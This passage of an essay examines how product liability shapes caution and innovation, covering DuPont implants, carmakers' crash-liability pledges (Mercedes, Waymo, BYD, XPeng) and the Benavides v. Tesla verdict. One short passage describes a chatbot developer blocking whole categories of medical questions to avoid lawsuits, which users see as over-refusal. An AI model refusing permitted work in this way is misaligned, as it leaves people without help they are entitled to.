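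DuPont stopped selling material for all permanent implants, not just jaw implants. Other suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo's model of this decision is short. Suppose the supplier's material costs nothing to make, and at a price p it can sell 1 − p units. Each unit also brings an expected legal loss of l. The supplier's profit is then (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest at:

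p = (1 + l)/2

With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and the supplier sells 0.5 units. With an expected loss of 0.6, the price rises to 0.8 and sales fall to 0.2. Once the expected loss reaches 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier leaves the market. The supplier gives up very little if implants are a tiny part of its business, but the implant makers lose a material they can't do without.

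Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the original problems had been. After 1990 implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by US companies also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. DuPont's research into polymers did not decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm that some of them might have done.

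Liability can also keep new products from reaching the market. Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report, which concluded that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs.

Lawsuits against the maker itself have had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted seven years on average, the company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same product category. Its competitors also became less likely to apply in that category, by about half as much. Other categories were unaffected, and applications recovered after the case ended.

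The companies kept inventing during this period. They filed more safety-related patents, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuit had fewer reported injuries and deaths. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain some of that improvement.

Publicity can lead manufacturers to redesign products even when they aren't held liable. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. Still, according to Brookings, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to other radiation diagnostic technologies. Manufacturers also revived an old method of building images that could cut the dose by 80 to 90% in some uses, although it was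 slower and produced images unfamiliar to radiologists. A researcher who looked only at the new scanners might well have attributed the changes to the lawsuits rather than the publicity.

### Doctors, suppliers and shared software

People and companies have responded to liability by taking more precautions each time they act, withdrawing from the market, or redesigning the product. All three responses are possible with automated systems, but the older evidence applies to some responses better than others.

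Doctors are the least reliable guide to how manufacturers will behave when the question is extra precaution. Suppose a certain mistake leads to a lawsuit once in a million uses. A doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would expect one such suit every 200 years, and might either ignore the risk or fear it far too much. Jotwell mentions some evidence that doctors respond more to perceived liability than to actual liability. A company whose software handles 100 million uses a year would expect 100 suits. At $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, enough to justify a careful calculation by engineers and lawyers.

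Such a company should be less prone to excessive caution out of fear. It can still be too cautious if it pays for crashes but not for most false alarms, since multiplying both by 100 million doesn't change their ratio. The problem may be smaller for carmakers than in medicine in one respect, because civilian hospitals and doctors often earn money from an extra test, while a carmaker earns nothing from a needless stop.

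Central control also makes the response to liability more uniform. A doctor in Texas can change habits when Texas changes its law, but a company that uses one braking threshold nationwide has to set it for either the average state's law or the harshest. Studies of state laws are therefore more likely to detect liability's effect on where a company launches than on how its cars brake.

Redesign should be much easier in software. An implant maker has to develop a new device and seek approval for it, and can do little for patients who already have the old one. A software company can correct every car or chatbot within days. However, an update can't add a missing sensor, and making one carries a legal risk. Galasso and Luo note that a redesign can help a plaintiff argue that the original was defective, though states differ on whether courts will admit it as evidence. Lawyers therefore advise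 companies to think carefully before redesigning a product in the middle of a case. That advice is hard to follow when a case lasts seven years and the product changes every few weeks, and following it would leave a known fault in place.

Of these effects, withdrawal from the market may be the most likely to carry over to automated systems. A flaw in shared software can injure people wherever it runs, whereas a doctor's error usually injures one patient. Each successful claim also makes the next one easier, so a company can't rely on such losses averaging out. Galasso and Luo expect the supplier problem to arise in artificial intelligence and robotics, where large companies sell general-purpose components to start-ups that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. The developer of a general language model that small medical companies build into their products is in much the same position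 as DuPont.

Withdrawal can also be partial. DuPont kept supplying makers of other medical devices, and a chatbot developer could block medical questions and answer everything else. To the user this looks like over-refusal, but the developer has in effect left a small and risky market. The temptation to withdraw depends on what the company would lose. A robotaxi company can't give up automated driving without closing, whereas a carmaker that sells a Level 3 system as an optional extra can drop it and keep selling cars.

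## What have carmakers actually promised to pay for?

Some carmakers have publicly promised to pay when their automated systems crash a car. These pledges could help show whether liability makes automated cars more cautious, because a pledge can change who pays while the law stays the same. But a pledge is only a useful test if it moves a real cost onto the company, and some of the best-known ones move very little.

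### The promises of October 2015

Volvo, Google and Mercedes made their promises within a few days of each other. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told a seminar at the Swedish embassy in Washington that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, as Korosec reported in *Volvo CEO* (2015). Google and Mercedes told the television program *60 Minutes* that once their technology was on sale, they would accept liability if it was at fault.

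None of the three explained how long the promise would last, how much it would cover, or whose insurance would pay first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?* pointed out that none of them sold a self-driving car to the public or were known to have signed anything binding. Volvo planned to let customers in Gothenburg try 100 such cars in 2017, on about 50 kilometers of selected roads. Its pledge had major exemptions and applied mainly to official trials, according to CarAdvice's *‘Very significant’: The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars*.

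Other carmakers declined to join in. Audi's spokesman said it was too early to take a position when none of its cars had a highly automated mode, and General Motors' spokesman said much the same.

### Mercedes and Drive Pilot

Mercedes made the first pledge for a car that customers could buy. It covered Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system for slow traffic on mapped highways. In March 2022, Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept full legal responsibility whenever the system was active, so drivers would not be responsible for a crash. Nelson and Niehaus (2022), two lawyers writing for the insurance trade, called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers.

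Other accounts of the same announcement described a much narrower promise. Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged* describes a promise to pay only when a fault in the technology directly caused the crash, and not when the driver had failed in their "duty of care". The car gives the driver a ten-second warning to take over, and *The Sunday Times*' motoring site was among those asking what happens after that.

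According to that site's report, *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, the company's responsibility ends once the ten seconds are up, even if the driver hasn't taken over. IMI's *Why Mercedes-Benz is taking responsibility for its Drive Pilot technology* reports that Mercedes' British branch said the pledge applied only to Germany for the time being.

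The broad version of the promise reappeared when Drive Pilot reached the United States. Superpunch's *Mercedes says it will accept liability for accidents* (2023) quotes a Los Angeles Times report that the manufacturer, not the driver, takes on liability if the driver operated the system properly.

In its fullest statement, given to ABC News and printed in Korn's *What it's like to experience Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot automated system* (2023), Mercedes made two promises. It would stand behind the product if a customer used it as instructed and it failed "to perform as designed". It would also take responsibility when someone had shown that the system caused the collision. A car could still hit a motorcycle while its software worked exactly as designed, and only the second promise would cover that crash.

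### Koopman's objection and the contract

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, answered in September 2023 with a blog post titled "No, Mercedes-Benz will NOT take the blame for a Drive Pilot crash". According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Koopman argued that Mercedes had accepted liability for product defects, which the law already imposes, but not the liability a negligent human driver would have.

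The difference matters a lot to a victim. Suppose a car in a traffic jam runs into a stopped motorcycle and does $15,000 of harm. If a person was driving, the rider mostly has to show that the driver failed to stop. If a computer was driving and its maker is responsible only for defects, the rider has to show what was wrong with the design. That would probably take an expert on braking software and a proposed alternative design, which could easily cost more than $15,000.

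Koopman would close this gap with a federal law that gives computer drivers a duty of care and holds the manufacturer responsible for any breach. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), Koopman also thinks the law could help carmakers sell automated cars, because buyers would know when the manufacturer had to pay.

The American contract largely supports Koopman. Mercedes-Benz USA's *Special Terms and Conditions for Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT Subscription Services* (2024) contain no promise to pay for crashes. Mercedes disclaims liability for misuse, for other people's negligence, and for claims arising from a customer's breach of the terms. Customers must keep the sensors clean, put nothing on the roof, make sure anyone else who drives the car has watched the instruction video, and be ready to take over when prompted or "due to obvious circumstances". The last condition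 is hard to meet while watching a film, which the system allows.

The customer's own insurance pays first. If Drive Pilot causes $20,000 of damage to the owner's car and the owner's policy covers it, Mercedes owes nothing for that damage. The customer also waives subrogation, an insurer's right to recover its payment from whoever was at fault. In this case the contract gives the owner less than ordinary law might have.

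Changing Lanes stresses that Mercedes limits its liability for "all claims", including negligence and product liability, but omits that the limits don't apply to death or personal injury. An owner who breaks a wrist in the crash keeps the usual legal rights, though the claim goes to private arbitration unless the owner opted out within 30 days of signing. The motorcyclist never signed the contract, so its limits shouldn't affect their claim. For injuries, the contract leaves Mercedes with roughly the liability it already had under product liability law, which was Koopman's point.

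In an account of the law last updated in May 2024, Mercedes-Benz says that liability is shared among driver, owner and manufacturer, with the manufacturer liable for product defects in automated and conventional cars alike. The company calls this a balanced distribution of risk that protects victims. That is a fair defense of the arrangement in Germany, where an insurer normally pays the victim without arguing about software. It is less convincing in American states where the victim has to prove that somebody was at fault. Bigelow (2023), in *Do today's laws cover liability for Level 3?*, reports that Mercedes considered existing law sufficient there too.

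A carmaker's promise to pay damages can't protect a driver from being convicted and sentenced for a crime. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) give the example of an automated car that runs a red light and kills someone without ever asking the driver to take over. They argue that existing law isn't adequate for such cases.

### Waymo as the operator

Waymo is in a different position because it carries passengers in its own driverless cars. According to Changing Lanes, it acts as the legal operator in every market and accepts liability for how its system drives. It remains responsible for the driving in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics. Changing Lanes mentions no time limit or cap on that liability. Waymo can presumably still argue that another motorist caused a crash, but it has no driver of its own to blame.

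Tesla's owner's manual, by contrast, makes the driver responsible at all times when using its supervised system. A jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Florida that killed one person and severely injured another. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and punitive damages added $200 million.

Waymo has never lost a verdict like this, which Changing Lanes attributes to the company's acceptance of liability. A simpler explanation is Waymo's safety record, since it reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities.

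### The Chinese pledges

The most generous promises now come from China and cover Level 2 systems. BYD, the country's largest maker of electric and hybrid cars, first pledged to cover automated parking in July 2025. In May 2026 it extended the pledge to supervised city driving, for new buyers and for owners who upgrade to its latest software (BYD, 2026). Yinwang, a Huawei-controlled company that supplies driving systems to carmakers, followed within a month.

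周 and 周 (2026), in *车企集体推出智驾“兜底”服务，但真能“兜”得住吗？*, compared the main schemes for the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper. One million yuan is about $140,000.

| Company | What the pledge covers | Period | Ceiling | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, July 2025 | Automated parking | Life of the car | None | BYD |
| BYD, May 2026 | Supervised city driving | One year | None | BYD |
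| Yinwang, June 2026 | City and highway driving, parking | Up to three years | 3 to 5 million yuan | Accounts differ |
| XPeng, April 2025 | Supervised driving and parking | Yearly, for 239 yuan | 1 million yuan | The owner's insurer |

周 and 周 report that Yinwang's customers can choose whether to claim on their own insurance first. The blog 科技创新plus (2026), in *辅助驾驶进入“责任竞争”阶段，兜底机制需要看清细节*, says they must claim on their own insurance first, and that Yinwang then pays no more than 100,000 yuan for damage to the car. The blog clearly favors BYD, so 周 and 周's newspaper report is probably more reliable.

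In an ordinary accident, who pays first matters more than the maximum payout. If a car scrapes a wall and the repair costs 8,000 yuan, BYD pays the 8,000 and the owner's insurance premium stays the same. Under XPeng's scheme, the owner's insurer pays, and the owner's premium may rise the next year. Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (2026) describes an owner whose policy, from an unnamed company, would contribute 500 yuan (about $70) to an accident costing less than 10,000. That owner also needed a police report. Another carmaker, Avatr, advertises coverage of up to 6 million yuan but, like XPeng, pays only after the owner's insurance has paid.

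Neither BYD nor Yinwang pays if the driver was drunk or speeding, had modified the car, or was using it for ride-hailing or freight. They also exclude crashes in heavy rain, in thick fog or on roads outside the system's approved area, where the software is presumably more likely to fail. Even in a covered crash, they don't pay for lost wages, emotional distress or the fall in the car's resale value. BYD also won't pay medical costs above the public health insurance standard.

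Drivers must also take over promptly when the system alerts them to. XPeng's coverage continues for five seconds after its driving features disengage, which gives some protection to a driver who has just taken over, but its parking coverage ends as soon as the parking feature disengages.

Even with these exclusions, BYD's pledge does far more than Mercedes' to change who pays. In early 2026, China's Supreme People's Court confirmed that the human is still the driver when a Level 2 system is on, so without the pledge the driver or the driver's insurer would bear the loss.

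### What a pledge can tell a buyer

Buyers can't easily test how often a driving system fails, but they can see whether its maker is willing to pay for the failures. Changing Lanes therefore proposes that regulators treat a company's acceptance of liability as a quick test of its confidence in its system. Economists call such a costly promise a signal, and it works when only companies with reliable systems can afford to make it.

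Suppose one maker's system causes 1 crash a year per 1,000 cars and another's causes 20, with an average payout of $5,000. A pledge to pay for these crashes costs the first maker $5 per car and the second $100. If buyers will pay $40 more for a car with a pledge, the first maker gains $35 and the second loses $60, so only the first has reason to offer one. But if the second maker can avoid paying four claims out of five, its cost falls to $20 and it profits from making the same pledge. Buyers then can't use the pledge to tell which system causes fewer crashes.

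By this standard the 2015 promises were weak signals, because companies with no cars on sale had no crashes to pay for. Mercedes' pledge was cheap too, if it added so little to what the law already required. BYD's pledge should be expensive for a company with a bad system. Its coverage is widest in parking, where crashes are slow and cheap, and it leaves out highways, where they are fast and expensive. That fits the theory quite well, but buyers can't infer much from the pledge about how the system performs at high speed.

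Refusing to make a pledge is harder to interpret. Audi's reason in 2015 was simply that it had nothing to pledge for.

BYD has offered one piece of evidence that buyers respond to such pledges. According to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026), use of automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the 2025 pledge, while accident rates stayed close to zero. The pledge may well have contributed to such a large increase. But BYD hasn't explained whether the percentages measure how many owners have ever tried the feature or how much of all parking is automated, and there is no comparison with a similar carmaker that made no pledge. BYD's software may also have improved over the same period.

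Higher use shows that people trusted the promise, but they might have trusted it even if the system were bad. The accident rate is a better test of whether the promise was an accurate sign of the system's quality. A rate "close to zero" is encouraging, but BYD gave no figure that a buyer could compare with human parking or a rival's system.

The signal also depends on the company paying claims honestly, and the company holds most of the evidence. 周 and 周 report that the driving data are in encrypted records that the owner can't read independently, and that the carmaker decides whether a claim qualifies. The terms don't define how quickly a driver must take over. An analyst they interviewed, 叶正平 (Ye Zhengping), warned that weaker companies might copy the generous promises to attract buyers, then tighten the terms once claims mounted. Chinese carmakers' earlier guarantees against battery fires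 partly support this worry. Some owners received compensation, but other claims failed because the criteria were unclear or the data were missing.

Gasgoo reports that an outside body, the Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center, now runs a system that checks vehicle logs and dashcam footage for 180,000 cars from three brands. In 2025 it issued more than 500 reports and found 95% of claims eligible, and some owners received money the next day. These figures make it unlikely that those brands routinely refuse claims, but they don't count owners who read the exclusions and never claimed. Approved claims can also pay very little, as with the owner who received 500 yuan.

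### Did any system become more cautious?

In the braking formula, a pledge raises *a*, the company's share of crash losses, and leaves *b*, its share of the cost of false alarms, unchanged, so it should make the car brake more readily. Whether that is excessive depends on how readily the car braked before the pledge.

In the earlier example, a crash costs $1,000,000, a false alarm costs $2,000 and the company bears a quarter of the false-alarm cost. If supervising drivers and their insurers normally absorb most crash losses and the company bears a tenth, its car brakes when the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 0.5%. The efficient threshold is 0.2%, so the car is not cautious enough. A pledge to pay for all crash losses would lower the threshold to 0.05% and make the car too cautious, while a pledge that raised the company's share to a quarter would bring the threshold to the efficient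 0.2%. BYD's exclusions could therefore improve its cars' braking from society's point of view, even though they leave some owners out of pocket.

A pledge could also change how often the car hands control back. If coverage depends on the driver taking over when prompted, the company can reduce its payouts by making the car prompt earlier and more often. The system would then feel overcautious to the driver, even if the car never braked for a hazard that wasn't there.

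There is very little published evidence on whether either thing has happened. On Korn's test drive of Drive Pilot in Los Angeles, the system didn't tailgate or brake hard, and it signaled that the driver had to take over with flashing lights, beeping and a tug on the seat belt. But this was one ride, with a Mercedes engineer in the car. Mercedes had also made its pledge while it was still introducing the system, so there was hardly an earlier version to compare it with.

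BYD would be a better case, since its parking system was in use before the pledge. But the company's announcements don't include counts of needless stops, abandoned parking attempts or takeover requests before and after July 2025, and its usage figures don't measure these. The city-driving pledge will be even harder to judge, because BYD announced new sensors and a new driving model at the same event, and a change in how the cars drive could come from the pledge, the sensors or the model.

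BYD's pledge covers city driving but not highway driving, so comparing the two would be useful. If city driving became more hesitant after May 2026 and highway driving didn't, liability would be a plausible reason. Comparing cars still within their year of coverage to cars past it would be less informative, because both probably run the same software.

### Careless drivers

If BYD will pay for a crash, the driver has less reason to prevent it. Ye expects some owners to assume the system is reliable and stop watching the road, which could increase crashes in the short term. Talley's model also predicts that fully compensated victims will take less care.

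周 and 周 describe a crash in October 2025 in which a car with its driving system on hit a broken-down truck on an expressway and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for 13 seconds. The crash clearly shows what inattention can do at Level 2, but there is no sign that a pledge caused it. BYD had not yet made its promise about city driving, and that promise doesn't cover highways.

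Drivers still have strong reasons to be careful. A pledge doesn't undo their injuries or protect them from prosecution, and a driver who ignores a takeover request may lose the coverage. But these incentives only work on people who know about them, and many owners will have seen the advertisement but not the exclusions. BYD's near-zero accident rate suggests that carelessness hasn't been a serious problem in parking, where a mistake usually damages only a bumper, but mistakes in city traffic are much more dangerous.

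At Level 3, the danger is in the handover from the system to the driver. Daniel Sperling, a transportation researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Korn that some drivers need up to 18 seconds to re-engage, while Drive Pilot allows ten. A driver could therefore use the system as intended and still respond too late.

A company that pays for crashes has a reason to watch its drivers more closely. Mercedes can disable Drive Pilot if it detects that the driver is asleep, has reclined the seat or has unfastened the seat belt. Drivers may find this irritating, but it puts the burden of caution on the person whose inattention creates the risk. Making the car brake more readily would put part of that burden on the traffic behind.

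## Does responsibility lead carmakers to limit or withdraw automated driving?

A carmaker can limit what it pays for crashes without changing how its cars brake. It can let its automated system work only where crashes are rare and cheap, or it can sell a system that the driver has to supervise, so that the driver is normally responsible for a crash. Mercedes and BMW have done both. They sold Level 3 systems that worked in very few places, and in 2026 they began replacing them with Level 2 systems that work in many more.

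### Where drivers could look away

When Mercedes' Drive Pilot reached German customers in 2022, it worked in dense traffic on some stretches of the Autobahn at up to 60 km/h, according to New Mobility News' *Germany allows Mercedes to drive autonomously up to 95 kph* (2024). It also needed a car ahead to follow. An update announced in Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) raised the limit to 95 km/h in flowing traffic and allowed the system on the whole 13,191 km Autobahn network "under certain conditions". The option cost at least 5,950 euros.

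Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and where the road markings were readable. American customers paid $2,500 a year for it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote the highway, daylight and speed limits into its permit. But the company may have proposed those limits itself, so the permit doesn't show who wanted them.

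BMW's version, Personal Pilot, cost 6,000 euros and was available only in Germany. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* gives the system's speed limit as 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. Unlike earlier systems, Personal Pilot also worked in the dark.

BMW's Level 2 system, Highway Assistant, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they watch the road. In the United States, where BMW has not offered Level 3, the limit is 85 mph, according to InsideEVs.

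| System | Level | Where it worked | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany, 2022 | 3 | Some Autobahn stretches, dense traffic | 60 km/h |
| Drive Pilot, Germany, 2025 | 3 | Whole Autobahn network, flowing traffic | 95 km/h |
| Drive Pilot, United States | 3 | Some highways in two states, daylight, good weather | 64 km/h |
| BMW Personal Pilot | 3 | German motorways, day or night | 60 km/h |
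| BMW Highway Assistant | 2 | Motorways, driver watching | 130 km/h in Germany, 137 km/h in the US |

BMW later offered both of its systems in the same 7 Series. One drove at up to 130 km/h but required the driver to watch the road. The other, a Level 3 system, didn't require this but drove at only up to 60 km/h. Responsibility for a crash shifts to the manufacturer when the Level 3 system is driving, so liability is an obvious explanation for its lower speed. S&P Global, whose analysts follow the car industry, says that Level 3 systems remain narrowly limited because manufacturers assume liability while the systems are active.

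But letting the driver look away also makes the engineering much harder. Suppose a system misses one hazard every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 misses. The car would crash once every million miles with the driver watching, and once every 10,000 miles with the driver reading.

Speed adds to the difficulty. During a ten-second warning to take over, a car travels 167 meters at 60 km/h and 361 meters at 130 km/h, and its braking distance at the higher speed is almost five times as long. Even a company that paid no damages and cared only about preventing injuries would therefore set tighter limits at Level 3. Liability is to blame only if the actual limits are tighter than that company would choose, and S&P Global doesn't try to show that they are.

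### Approval rules and liability rules

Carmakers also need official approval to sell these systems. In Europe and many other countries, approval follows technical regulations agreed at the United Nations. One of these, Regulation 157, covers Level 3 driving on motorways and originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, which is enough to explain the first Drive Pilot's limit.

An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the speed cap to 130 km/h. BMW launched Personal Pilot in 2024 at less than half that speed. Mercedes chose 95 km/h for its update and said it hoped to reach 130 by the end of the decade. Something other than the cap held both companies back, and it could have been sensing, cost, liability or all three.

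Under Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, the car must keep checking that the driver is paying attention, and the driver remains responsible. S&P Global explains that companies can sell an approved Level 2 system widely, while Level 3 also needs a change in each country's national law. Only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have made that change. A carmaker would therefore have a reason to prefer Level 2 even if the rules on damages were the same for both levels.

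National laws, not the two UN regulations, decide who pays after a crash. The usual summary, that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward, understates how much these laws differ.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers using Level 3 systems to turn their attention from the road. They must take over when the system signals them to, or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving. The Act raises the maximum compensation for death and injury from 5 million to 10 million euros when an automated system was in control. But the owner's insurer still normally pays the victim, and the manufacturer is liable only for defects. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 therefore oversimplifies the position in Germany, where most European Level 3 driving has taken place.

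Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorized car drives while it is driving itself. The company that obtained the authorization must answer to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorization. Compensation falls under an earlier act from 2018, which has the insurer pay the injured person first and then lets it try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

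China is considering the most direct transfer of responsibility to carmakers. On August 25, 2026, the government submitted a draft amendment of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. According to Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026), the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for an accident while the autonomous function is on. Drivers would remain responsible for crashes under Level 2 "assisted driving". The committee normally reads a bill three times before voting, so the wording could still change.

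### A handover just before the crash

An expert interviewed by Yicai Global pointed out that the Chinese draft doesn't cover a system that switches itself off moments before an accident. Suppose a car traveling at 100 km/h detects a blocked lane too late and returns control to the driver 1.5 seconds before impact. The car covers about 42 meters in that time, and few drivers who had been reading could prevent the crash. If responsibility depends on whether the system was on at impact, the driver is liable. Such a rule would also reward the manufacturer for having the system hand over control early and often, as a pledge that depends on prompt takeovers can.

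UN Regulation 157 largely prevents last-second handovers in the systems it covers. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. It must also record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. British law protects the person in the driver's seat until the time allowed for taking over has run out. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Companies therefore can't use a late handover to avoid reporting a crash, but the requirement doesn't determine who pays for it.

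Courts will still have to decide the harder cases, such as a driver who had eight seconds, looked up and steered the wrong way.

### Why three companies withdrew

In 2025, Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, was the first to shelve its Level 3 program, AutoDrive. S&P Global attributed the decision to high cost, the complexity of validating the system and limited consumer interest.

In January 2026 it emerged that the updated Mercedes S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Tobias Mueller, a spokesman, said Mercedes didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and that a much more useful one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that it had reassessed American regulation, which requires companies to certify Level 3 systems state by state.

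BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series.

None of these explanations mentions liability. That doesn't prove much, because a company that hopes to sell automated cars has little reason to say it fears being sued over them. But the reasons the companies gave are believable. An American commuter who spends 20 minutes in slow highway traffic on 220 days a year would get about 73 hours of reading time from Drive Pilot for $2,500, or $34 an hour. If darkness, rain or faster traffic rules out half of those hours, the price rises to $68 an hour.

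The cost of ordinary crashes looks small by comparison. At an average of 20 mph, those 73 hours come to roughly 1,500 miles. Robohub estimates that human-caused crashes cost 6 cents a mile. If the system crashed as often as people do, the annual bill would be about $90, which Mercedes could have paid out of the subscription.

A single enormous verdict would be different. A $243 million judgment comes to $24,300 per car if a company has sold 10,000 Level 3 cars, but $243 per car if it has sold a million. An optional extra on a luxury sedan is thus somewhat like DuPont's five cents' worth of implant material, where the sales were too small to justify the legal risk. Liability could plausibly have mattered in this way, though fatal crashes should be rare in a traffic jam at 40 mph.

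Some commentators also blame the supply of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Dnistran reports that Mercedes ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar in 2024 because Luminar had not met the terms. *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, by Jacobs, argues that this effectively prevented Drive Pilot from expanding. Ending the contract may have made the decision to pause easier, but Mercedes was still preparing to launch the 95 km/h version in December 2024.

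Hardware costs are a stronger explanation. A Level 3 car needs duplicate steering, braking and power systems because the driver may not be ready when one of them fails. WardsAuto reports that adding these duplicates is the main step in upgrading Mercedes' new Level 2 system to Level 3. At Level 2 the driver is the backup, so the company avoids both the cost of the duplicates and much of the legal responsibility. Because Level 2 always brings both benefits, a company's choice of it doesn't by itself show which one persuaded the company.

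Comparing Germany with the United States gives weak evidence that fear of lawsuits wasn't the main reason for withdrawing Level 3. If it were, Level 3 should have lasted longer in Germany, where an insurer pays most victims and a jury can't award punitive damages. But BMW, which sold Personal Pilot only in Germany, gave it up within months of Mercedes' American decision, and S&P Global expects Drive Pilot to disappear from the updated German models too.

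Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing an S-Class-based Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. Both would make it responsible for more driving than Drive Pilot did. A company deterred mainly by liability would be unlikely to invest in them, unless it expected the technology to improve so much that the risk hardly mattered.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Choosing Level 2 doesn't fully protect a carmaker either. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped the phone he had been talking on and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

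McGee was obviously at fault. WYSU (2025) reported that he told police at the scene he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later settled with the victims. Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* adds that in the three months he had owned the car, it had shut off Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention, including once on the drive when he ran the stop sign. Each time, he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

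The victims argued that Tesla should have foreseen drivers like McGee. They claimed three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and its emergency braking didn't respond to obstacles outside the lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims but let the main design claims and the request for punitive damages go to trial. The jury could therefore hear about Tesla's marketing, including a 2016 video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

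In August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. This is a serious argument against the emergency-braking claim but less convincing against the other two, because a car that refused to run Autopilot on that road, or locked McGee out for longer, might have left him with no system to rely on.

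Tesla also said that the victims' experts had found no 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Level 2 system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). She had sanctioned Tesla four months earlier, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

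Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. If the court rejects their main arguments, they want it to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

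A driver's share of the blame protects a carmaker more against claims by its own customers than against claims by bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault, as McGee was, would have recovered nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, so their compensation from Tesla was reduced only by McGee's share.

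In this case Tesla's liability came to far more than a third of the harm. The $243 million it owed was almost 1.9 times the victims' total losses, and that ratio is the company's share of crash losses, *a* in the braking formula. But a company can't plan around one verdict. If nine other similar crashes led to no payment, the average share over the ten would be about 0.19, which is low enough to encourage boldness.

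### What the verdict asks of Level 2 systems

If carmakers take the verdict seriously, the easiest response is to make their Level 2 systems more like the Level 3 ones they are dropping, with a list of permitted roads and stricter checks on the driver. According to Marquette Law School, the jury probably accepted the lack of road limits and the weak driver checks as defects. Neither change would make a car brake more often, but customers might lose the system on quiet country roads where it usually worked well.

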